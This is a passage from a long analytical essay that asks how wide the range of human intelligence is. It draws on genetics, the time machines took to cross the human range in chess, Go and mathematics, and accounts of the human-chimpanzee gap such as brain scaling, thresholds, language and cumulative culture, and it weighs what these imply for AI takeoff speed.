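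If we compare researchers by subtracting their paper counts, the gap between the best and a mediocre one is almost certain to be larger than the gap between a mediocre one and a chimpanzee. If a mediocre researcher writes one paper and the best writes ten, the best is nine papers ahead, while the mediocre researcher is at most one paper ahead of a chimpanzee or a mouse. On a log scale, the gap between the mediocre researcher and the animals is larger, because the distance from one paper to zero is infinite. Since all other animals score zero, counting papers can show how much scientists differ from one another but not how far they are above a chimpanzee.

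AI Impacts also concedes that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain some of the differences. Tests of general mental ability only partly predict job performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, give correlations from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.58 for professional and managerial ones. More recent estimates in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* run from 0.32 for simple jobs to 0.50 for complex ones, and a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* questions whether the correlation rises with job complexity, since a newer set of studies found small correlations that hardly varied with it.

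A long-running study that Hsu describes provides better evidence that ability matters at the very top. It followed people who had scored in the top 1% on tests at about age 13. Those who had scored at the level of one in 10,000 were considerably more likely than the rest to earn doctorates, patents and tenure, though early recognition may also have helped them.

### Harmful mutations and practice

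Grace's main candidate for why people differ in intelligence is mutational load, the combined harm of slightly damaging mutations. Hsu's work suggests what this could look like numerically.

In Hsu's simplified model, 10,000 places in our DNA affect intelligence, and each has a 10% chance of carrying a slightly harmful variant. The average person has 1,000 harmful variants. Someone three standard deviations below average in intelligence has about 1,100, and someone three above has about 900. Nearly the whole human range therefore spans a difference of about 200 variants out of 10,000. But the figure of 10,000 is a rough guess, based on a signal of about 40 DNA differences for each standard deviation of intelligence. The random noise in Hsu's data was larger, at 50 to 100 differences.

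*Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) raises a problem for explanations based on general faults, such as less efficient neurons. Such faults should make a person worse at nearly everything, but many people are brilliant in some fields and hopeless in others. Faults that each affect only a few abilities would explain uneven talents better, but the abilities they affect would need to overlap enough to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others.

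Upbringing and schooling matter too. Raw scores on intelligence tests rose over the last century, in some cases by the equivalent of 30 IQ points, and genes can't have changed that fast. American adults in 1900 had spent an average of about seven years in school. Yet Hsu also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the IQs of identical twins raised apart, and only 0.05 between those of unrelated children adopted into the same family. These results are compatible. Deprivation can lower scores a great deal, but it causes little of the variation in the twin and adoption studies, which mostly cover people who grew up in reasonably good conditions.

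*Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, by the AI writer Matthew Barnett, gives practice a larger role. In his first explanation, Barnett distinguishes the ability to learn a task from skill at a task already learned. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen would easily beat him, but Carlsen has practised for several hours a day since he was five. Barnett expects people with the same background and motivation to learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, whereas a mouse couldn't learn chess at all.

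Wechsler's data can't separate the two. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* points out that he used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now, not what that person could achieve. Still, the largest ratio in the table above, 3.81, is for a learning test. This counts against the idea that people learn at nearly the same speed, though that range may still be small compared with the gap between people and mice.

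Barnett accepts that some people may be unable to learn calculus however hard they try. His second explanation is that they have faults in a shared design, like the slow cars in Grace's yard of rocket cars. He goes further than Grace and predicts that people with no harmful mutations or other deficits would learn almost equally well. This prediction is hard to test because no such people exist.

### Hsu's 100 standard deviations

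If faults hold people back, someone without them might be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Hsu estimates that there are about 100 standard deviations of room above the average. Suppose that N places in our DNA affect intelligence, that each has a good and a bad variant of equal effect, and that the two are equally common. The average person has N/2 good variants, and the standard deviation is √N/2. Someone with all N good variants would be above average by

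(N/2) ÷ (√N/2) = √N standard deviations,

which is 100 if N is 10,000. Hsu guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was about 6 standard deviations above average.

The result is smaller if bad variants are rare. In Hsu's model with 1,000 harmful variants per person, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. Removing all 1,000 would raise a person by about 33 standard deviations, still more than five times von Neumann's lead. Alexander translated Hsu's 100 standard deviations into an IQ of "1000 or so", but at 15 points per standard deviation, the IQ would be 1,600. Neither number means much as an IQ, because far too few people exist to define such a rank.

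The calculation also assumes that the effects of genes keep adding up. Hsu explains that they seem to do so among ordinary people because, when harmful variants are rare, any two seldom occur in the same person, so their interactions hardly matter. But effects that add up over a small range may not do so over a larger one, and removing all 1,000 harmful variants is about ten times as large a change as going from an average person to one three standard deviations above. If each removal helps less than the last, perhaps because the brain runs short of energy or space, the total gain could be much smaller.

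Hsu replies that plant and animal breeders have already bred populations far outside their original range. In an experiment that began in the late nineteenth century, breeders selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations. The two strains now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection for high oil still raises oil content. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

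This is good evidence that selection can take a trait far beyond its natural range, but weaker evidence that it could shift intelligence by 100 standard deviations. The maize strains moved in opposite directions, so neither is 32 standard deviations from where it started. Chickens are also close to a limit on egg-laying, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg. And thinking may depend more than oil content does on many parts working well together.

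Alexander also suggested, based on Hsu's figure, that if evolution had done something similar to chimpanzees, there might be enough room for people to differ from each other as much as an average person differs from a mouse. But the standard deviations here are units of human variation, and nearly all people fall within a range of about six. If humans were 100 of these units above chimpanzees, the human range would be only about a sixteenth of the gap, as in Yudkowsky's diagram. The human range could still be larger than the gap if each standard deviation represented much more intelligence than the one below it, as on a scale that doubles every 15 IQ points.

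## How long machines took to pass from weak to strong human performance

The time a machine takes to improve from weak to strong human performance at a task is another way to gauge the range of human ability. If all people are close to each other in intelligence and far above chimpanzees, a machine that starts from nothing should take a long time to match the weakest person and very little time after that to match the strongest.

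How much time a steadily improving machine would spend near human level depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) suggested a scale meant to reflect the evolutionary work behind each mind and the complexity of its brain. It put nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Starting from zero and gaining two points a year, a machine would match a chimpanzee after 49 and a half years and a modern human six months later. On the zoological IQ scale that Alexander imagined in 2017, where Einstein scores 200, a steadily improving machine would spend three quarters of the time it took to reach Einstein's level inside the human range.

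Alexander used the 2015 scale to explain why some people feared a "hard takeoff". His example was a machine that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by 1 February.

### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts looked for cases where machines had already crossed the human range. Chess programs rose from about 1300 to 2800 Elo in roughly forty years, and Go programs covered most of the range of human ratings in about 25. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and the program Chinook reached world-class play in 1994. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beating the champion Ken Jennings in 2011, but AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

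AI Impacts later dated the crossings more carefully. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program was rated about 800, the level of a beginner. That rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, above Garry Kasparov's best of 2851 and the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The programs therefore gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. By Elo's formula, their odds against any given opponent rose about 180,000-fold.

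Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that machines took more than 30 years to pass from weak to strong human performance. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, found that they took about two decades in that video game. The dates for checkers, or draughts, come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, which describes its data as somewhat unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test in which people or programs name what a photograph shows.

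| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) |
| Draughts | about 4 | about 38 (1956–1994) |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 20 (1998–2018) |
| ImageNet | over 14 | 3 (2012–2015) |

In all four games, machines spent longer inside the human range than below it, the opposite of what we would expect if that range were a thin band. ImageNet fits the thin band well, but its human range is narrow because nobody trains for years to label photographs. The five beginners got between 11% and 26% of the images wrong, and the expert, a single annotator with practice, got 5.1% wrong. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015.

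The results used as end points also differ in how clearly they show strong human performance. Chinook drew six games of checkers with the world champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 and won the title only because Tinsley, who had cancer, withdrew. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a StarCraft professional who seems to have placed 13th on that year's circuit, and the comparison with humans depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands.

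Machines can also take a long time to cross a small part of the human range. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson looked at software that detects this eye disease from photographs. In 1996, a program caught 88% of cases, compared with an average of 82% for specialists, but it also wrongly flagged 17% of healthy eyes, compared with 5% for specialists. Google's software matched specialists overall in 2016. Johnson describes this as about ten years' progress, though the dates are twenty years apart.

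Whether machines' passage from weak to strong human performance seems slow or sudden depends on the starting date. In 1997, according to Slate Star Codex, the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who gave it a large head start. As late as September 2015, no program had won a fair game against a professional. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. The passage therefore took about twenty years if counted from 1997, or six months if counted from September 2015. AlphaGo's next improvement was as abrupt. The October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May, a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. Chess programs had taken more than eight years to gain that much.

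### Why the calendar is a poor ruler

AI Impacts chose tasks on which machines and people were worth comparing, which excludes many of the fastest crossings of the human range. Electronic computers of the 1940s could add thousands of numbers in a second, so they spent almost no time at the level of human calculators. AI Impacts acknowledged that it hadn't properly investigated arithmetic and that its best-documented cases were board games. One of Alexander's readers at Slate Star Codex made the same point about contests between people and computers. Nobody holds one at compiling spreadsheets, because people would have no chance, or at political charm, because computers (in 2017) would have had none. This leaves the contests in which machines stay near the human level for a while.

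Games are also designed to spread human players over a wide range of skill. Chess and Go have lasted because they keep separating good players from slightly better ones, whereas any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly in an afternoon. But chess and Go barely distinguish between levels of ability below a human beginner's. A mouse can't play chess at all, and a program that can make legal moves and look a little way ahead already plays about as well as a person who has just learned the rules. This is probably why the table shows zero years before the beginner's level in chess, and we can infer little from that figure about the distance from a mouse to a person.

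A beginner at chess also lacks training rather than intelligence. ChessBase's *The Learning Curve for Chess Skill* points out that people develop skill at the game over many years. The blog post *Becoming an expert* mentions a player who became a grandmaster in 2022 after gaining almost 1,200 rating points in eight years. That is more than half the gain that took programs 49 years, and the player made it with the same brain. Training doesn't explain all the variation in skill. In a 2014 analysis by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues, which the post cites, deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance at games. But the range from untrained beginners to full-time professionals is bound to be wider than the range between the village idiot and Einstein would be if both had the same training.

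Then there is hardware. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program of 1984 had a rating of 1631 and ran on a 4-megahertz processor, and by 2005 a program had passed the best humans on a 1,200-megahertz processor. The clock speed had risen 300-fold. Speed buys less in chess than one might expect. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a program that examines every possible line d moves ahead (counting each side's move separately) must look at

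35^d positions.

Searching each further move takes 35 times as much computing, so a 300-fold increase adds only log 300 ÷ log 35 = 1.6 moves. Real programs skip most of the bad lines and search much deeper, but their depth still grows only linearly as computing grows exponentially. The slow rise of 43 points a year may therefore reflect the pace of chipmaking as much as the distance between a beginner and Kasparov.

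Machines would have crossed the human range in chess sooner if computing had grown faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year, the 300-fold increase that took chess programmers 21 years would have taken about four. They might still have needed time to invent better methods, but with the same human players, the range would have looked much narrower.

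Alexander suggested another explanation, that a machine's overall performance can fall within the human range because it is better than people at some skills and worse at others. The self-driving cars of 2017 judged distances and reacted better than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Suppose a job depends equally on calculation and judgement, each scored from 0 to 200. A weak worker scores 50 on both and a strong one 150 on both. A machine with perfect calculation and no judgement averages 100, halfway between the two workers. It overtakes the strong worker when its judgement passes 100. It has then spent its whole time in the human range raising its judgement from 0 to 100, without going from weak to strong human performance in either skill.

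Alexander accepted that this happens but was still surprised that the average so often fell inside the human range. The reader's remark about spreadsheets partly explains why, because people lose interest in the comparison when the average falls outside that range.

### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Mathematics avoids some of these problems. It wasn't invented as a contest, its questions range from primary school exercises to ones no human has answered, and recent models learned it along with many other things.

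| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | An OpenAI system solves 55% of a set of school word problems; a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds solves 60% |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| July 2025 | An OpenAI model reaches gold-medal standard |
| By September 2026 | Models reach 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians |
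| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The International Math Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that the company's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

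The FrontierMath result comes from Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected models to reach 32% by the end of 2026.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude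 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The last step in the table was therefore the joint work of a person and a machine.

Machines took five years and one month to get from the schoolchildren's level to the Riemann hypothesis. Alexander's hard takeoff scenario allowed one month for an even larger advance, starting from the level of a cow. Someone who expected mathematics to go like chess would have predicted 49 years. The hard takeoff forecast was closer in years, off by 5 rather than 44, but the chess forecast was closer as a ratio, off by a factor of less than 10 rather than about 60.

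The starting date matters even more. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic that most adults couldn't follow. If machines entered the human range then, they took seventy years to cross it. If they entered it in 2021, they spent 65 years below it and five inside, which looks like Yudkowsky's diagram. For mathematics as a whole, 2021 is more reasonable, since the Logic Theorist could do little except prove theorems in one narrow system and couldn't have read a school word problem. But for long periods in those 65 years, computers were too weak for anything like today's methods, so the 65 years don't measure how hard it is to build a weak mathematician.

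### How Yudkowsky revised his view

Yudkowsky accepts that he got the timing wrong, although his drawing has no time axis and the claim that people are close together in brain design doesn't imply how many years engineers need to cross the gap. In a 2023 interview he said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. In 2025, when a critic wrote that the chart was completely wrong, he agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time machines take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He wasn't retracting his claim about how much room there is above Einstein.

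He also defended part of the picture. He argued that the stretch in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, which is at most about five years, and that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Counting from GPT-4o's release in May 2024, the crossing to the Riemann hypothesis took two and a half years. That is far longer than a day or a month, but a small fraction of the time any of the board-game crossings took.

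Yudkowsky had also won a bet on mathematics. In early 2022 he and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected more gradual progress, recorded their odds that an AI would be capable of an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out the terms. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%, so the gold medal counts in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of about two. Both had considered it improbable, and the bet was about when a machine would reach one high level of skill, not how long it would spend at lower ones.

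Some defenders of the diagram attribute language models' slow progress through the human range to the way they learn. A model trained to predict human writing quickly gets about as good as typical writing, then improves more slowly because examples of brilliant reasoning are much rarer than examples of ordinary reasoning. On this account, a machine that learned in some other way might cross the same range in days. Others reply that models have kept improving smoothly as developers used more computing, with no obvious slowdown at the human level. The jump on FrontierMath from under 2% to 94% in less than two years fits that reply better. Imitation also can't explain the slow progress of the chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s, which worked mainly by searching through moves and still took decades to get from the level of club players to Kasparov's.

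## How a small difference in brains could give a large difference in achievement

A human brain is only about three and a half times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build cities and write proofs. There are four main explanations. Ability may rise steeply as brains get bigger or better. Language or open-ended learning may become possible only above a certain level. Knowledge that people share and build up over generations may account for most of the difference in achievement. Or natural selection may never have favoured, in chimpanzees, the skills humans excel at. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply very different gaps in intelligence between an individual chimpanzee and an individual person.

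### The same brains on four curves

A return curve shows how much output a mind gets from a given input. Let a chimpanzee's brain count as 1 unit of input, so that a human brain counts as 3.5 and a mouse's as about 0.001. The outputs then depend entirely on the curve:

| Return | Rule for output | Mouse | Chimpanzee | Human | Human minus chimpanzee | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
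| Logarithmic | Number of tenfold increases over a mouse's brain | 0 | 3 | 3.54 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Linear | Equal to input | 0.001 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Steep | Input to the power 5.5 | almost 0 | 1 | about 980 | about 980 | about 980 |
| Threshold | Equal to input up to 2, and 1,000 times input above that | 0.001 | 1 | 3,500 | 3,499 | 3,500 |

With a logarithmic return, the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human, while with a linear return it is smaller, as with brain mass itself. We chose the threshold's factor of 1,000 arbitrarily, so a threshold can "explain" a gap of any size. We can learn from it only if we have separate evidence of where it lies and what happens there.

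### Steep returns

Yudkowsky argued for large returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), but not to brain size alone. He thought most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning in how the brain processes information. Because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, he reasoned, humans would have evolved in much less time if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough.

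Differences among people are also evidence against explanations based on brain size alone. On the steep curve in the table, someone whose brain is 25% larger than average would have 3.4 times the average ability, which is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation between brain volume and test scores. Yudkowsky made a similar point about John von Neumann, whose scientific output was far more than twice the average although his brain was evidently not twice the average size.

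*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more emphasis on brain size. It describes people as running "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware" as chimpanzees, which fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's 2008 argument from brain design. The anatomical evidence is mixed. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* reports that Robert Barton and Chris Venditti found human frontal lobes to be no larger than expected for a brain of our size. But brain scans described in Science Focus' *We've finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp's* show more connections in the human prefrontal cortex than in a chimpanzee's or a macaque's.

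Yudkowsky's best argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were hardly worth having, natural selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. As Yudkowsky conceded, this shows that the returns to extra thinking did not fall off sharply, but gives almost no idea of how large they were.

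He also tried to infer the curve from the fossil record. Throat shapes, tools and campfires seemed to him to have improved at a steady or slightly rising pace, which suggested that later improvements had not become much harder. But calling the pace steady requires a unit of cognitive improvement, which nobody has. And if selection for intelligence became stronger over time, the pace could have stayed steady despite diminishing returns to each bit of selection.

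His reply to that possibility uses the mathematics of evolution. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N it takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefits of successive mutations had shrunk very far, evolution would nearly have stopped. This puts a floor under the benefit to reproduction, however, not under the benefit to thinking. Yudkowsky granted that the two can come apart, for instance if people compete to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer.

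In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi give another account of how a difference in degree could have large effects. They attribute human uniqueness to a general increase in the brain's capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* contrasts this with "silver bullet" theories that credit a single skill, such as tool use. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, apes and toddlers may differ on social tasks partly because those tasks demand more memory or attention, and the gap should be wider on tasks that involve more information.

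### A threshold

A flying squirrel loses height as it glides. If it could flap a little, it would lose height more slowly and travel somewhat further. Once its flapping provided enough power to hold its height, it could keep going until it tired. Near that point, a small increase in muscle power would turn a trip of tens of metres into one of kilometres.

Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to show how a small difference can have a large effect. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it produces slightly more. Starting with a million neutrons, a factor of 0.99 leaves about 43 after 1,000 rounds, while a factor of 1.01 gives about 21 billion. They think our ancestors probably crossed a similar threshold, but say they don't know what it was. It might have involved communication, abstract concepts or a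 combination of several abilities.

A gradual increase in memory can create a new ability. *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, follows Cantlon and Piantadosi in explaining that recognising the pattern ABAB requires holding at least four items in mind. An animal that can hold only three will never recognise the pattern, however often it appears. One species could therefore have an ability that another lacks even if their brains differ only in degree.

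The most popular candidate for this small difference is language. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls symbolic language a "zero-to-one difference", because any educated human, but no chimpanzee, can learn a good deal about the history of life or the limits of space travel. The bonobo Kanzi learned a few hundred symbols, which suggests that other apes start a little above zero. But he never came close to the language needed to learn physics, so there may still be a threshold between his abilities and ours.

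If language accounts for most of our success, the rest of the gap could be small. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people might have language plus perhaps 1.5 times the intelligence of other primates, a difference of less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. The figure is a guess, and evidence from people without language can't settle it. A girl known as Genie, who grew up in isolation until she was 13 and never acquired a first language, had an estimated mental age of five to eight when she was 14. But she had also suffered severe abuse and received little stimulation of any kind.

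The post concludes that a gain from language may be impossible to repeat. Some readers replied that people probably have only a crude version of whatever gave them their advantage, because ancestors with a slightly worse version would otherwise have taken over the world earlier. Yudkowsky had considered both sides and described a case in which the first small step matters most. Suppose that a society's success depends on its largest pool of shared thinking, and count one isolated person's thinking as 1:

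| Society | Largest shared pool |
|---|---|
| 100 million people who share nothing | 1 |
| 1,000 people who share 1% of their thinking | 10 |
| 1,000 people who share everything | 1,000 |
| 100 million people who share 1% of their thinking | 1 million |

A thousand people who share a little knowledge achieve more than a hundred million who share none, but even with perfect sharing they wouldn't achieve more than a hundred million who share a little. Yudkowsky gave the printing press as a counterexample. If starting to share knowledge had brought most of the benefit, a better way of sharing it should not have changed civilisation as much as printing did.

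### Cumulative culture

In 1854, Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the rainforest of Panama to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another that worked, and they were poisoned by plants and a toad they ate. Six died before a British party rescued the others with canoes and guides from the local Cuna people, who had lived well in the same forest for centuries.

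Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, tells this story in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) to show that a large brain is not enough even for hunting and gathering. He credits cumulative culture, in which each generation learns from the last, improves that knowledge and passes on more than any individual could have worked out alone. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky online in 2008, also gives culture much of the credit for human success.

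The best evidence for this view is that human achievement has changed greatly while human brains have hardly changed. Stewart-Williams points out in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that people went from stone tools to spacecraft in under ten thousand years, while chimpanzees are still fishing for termites with twigs. Genes can explain little of the difference between Stone Age and modern people, so it is risky to infer an individual's intelligence from what their civilisation can do.

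But Strain's failure doesn't show that an individual human is only slightly cleverer than a chimpanzee. To show that, we would need to see how a chimpanzee does with access to human culture. Kanzi had such access for most of his life and learned far less from it than an ordinary child does. At the very least, people must be much better at absorbing culture, and that is a difference between an individual human and an individual ape.

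Henrich and his colleagues add that culture helped create our large brains by favouring individuals who could store and use more of what others knew. Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* goes further and says that culture gave us large brains and intelligence, not the other way round. In that case, brain size is partly a result of the process it is supposed to explain. Mark Changizi, an evolutionary neurobiologist, argues in *Bursting the Bubble of Human Intelligence* that culture also adapted to our brains. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a reading instinct, so he thinks scripts came to resemble shapes that ape brains already recognised. He extends the idea to speech and music, which he admits is more radical. If he is right, much of our apparent distance from apes comes from well-designed symbols.

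### Evidence from imitation

Culture can accumulate only if people copy each other accurately. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on the comparison of toddlers and apes, thinks people are good at this because they can share goals and attention with others.

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested copying with a puzzle box, using a demonstration that included some useless steps. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* explains that apes skip the useless steps when such a box is transparent, but three- and four-year-old children copy them anyway. Psychologists call this overimitation, and they have not found it in apes. It increases with age, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, so it isn't just a childish mistake.

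Copying without understanding has an advantage when nobody knows why a method works, even though the apes' behaviour looks more sensible. Some traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, which prevents a serious disease called pellagra, but the cooks told researchers that adding it was just their custom. Someone who skipped every step that had no obvious purpose would leave out the ash.

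The difference in copying may be smaller than these results suggest. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* reports that when the workings of a box are hidden, chimpanzees copy all the steps about as often as children do. So chimpanzees can copy a sequence of actions but seem less willing to do so without a reason. *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) also notes that the non-Western groups in earlier studies all had a history of close contact with Western culture.

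Small differences in accuracy could still matter a great deal. If each person passes on a skill with probability p, the average number of people in the chain who have it is

1 / (1 − p).

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) that raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, from 10 people to 20. At 99%, the chain is 100 people long. Culture is therefore another example of a steep return, since a modest advantage in learning could produce a huge advantage in accumulated knowledge.

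### Knowledge lost in small groups

If the stock of knowledge depends on a population and not just on its members' brains, small or isolated groups should lose skills. Henrich's main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. In his 2004 model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the copies have a spread β, so a lucky learner occasionally surpasses the original. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

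−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

Skill falls if the population, N, is below e^(α/β − 0.577). This critical population is about 620 when α is seven times β and about 1,670 when α is eight times β, so a slightly harder skill needs a much larger population. A group that shrinks below the critical size gradually loses the skill, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

Critics have questioned both the model and the history. Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien objected that Henrich's result depends on the distribution of skill he assumed. In his model, the best of 10,000 learners is about 3.6 standard deviations above the best of 100, but if skill followed a bell curve, the difference would be only 1.3. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* found that under more cautious assumptions the Tasmanian model largely held up, but a related model of the Late Pleistocene did not. According to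 *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Dwight Read pointed to small populations that maintain very complex technology. Contact between groups may be one reason they can. In a simulation in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, exchange between distant camps could preserve rare skills even when populations were sparse.

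The Tasmanians may not have lost much, either. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which concluded that they gave up simple bone tools but made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. In the paper's experiment, people built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew further over the generations only when each person saw one predecessor's work, perhaps because more examples overloaded people's memory. But people who worked alone improved about as much, so the experiment produced little cumulative culture. The result also may not apply to technologies like canoes, which take much longer to test than a paper plane.

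Data on real toolkits give Henrich more support. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. How strongly this supports him depends on what "complex" means. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) showed in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population size matters much less in the models under another reasonable definition. Vaesen and Houkes (2017) found in *Complexity and technological evolution* that there is too little evidence to say whether technology in general becomes more complex over generations. The case that culture matters doesn't depend on Tasmania, but how much population size matters remains uncertain.

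### What evolution selected for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, which overlaps only slightly with being good at science, technology or culture. Some simple change to a chimpanzee might therefore improve its capacity for culture enormously, just as a neglected feature of a product can improve quickly once engineers start working on it. Natural selection also can't favor a trait for its future benefits, and an individual who passes on knowledge gains little from how it helps later generations.

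On this account, humans should have an enormous advantage in science and a much smaller one in the things chimpanzees evolved to do. The tests on apes and toddlers partly fit this, since chimpanzees were far better than the children at getting food with a stick. But nobody has compared adults of both species on a fair sample of the problems that chimpanzees face in the wild.

Christiano, who was arguing about AI, expected its usefulness to grow more smoothly than our ancestors' did, because developers do select for usefulness. If he is right, we can learn little from the leap from ape to human about how ability grows under constant selection for it, and the leap doesn't support Alexander's inference that intelligence is easy to scale up.

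Ngo found the argument plausible but not fully convincing. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Sharing knowledge requires trust and its rewards are delayed, but animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often starting among relatives. If a little culture would have been so useful to chimpanzees, it is odd that they never developed more of it. Ngo offered three possible reasons, with rough odds that each was the most important: evolution didn't select for cultural skills directly (45%), such skills aren't much use without better general and social abilities (40%), or they are too complex to evolve without those abilities (15%). He also doubted that AI developers would always notice simple improvements, since researchers neglected neural networks for years.

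### One pair of species

All four explanations start from the same comparison. Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and control their future, but among other animals, cleverer species don't seem to dominate less clever ones in general. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of chimpanzees, which live alongside leopards and lions but don't control them and are sometimes killed by them. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area takes charge, but stresses that this is an impression and not the result of a study.

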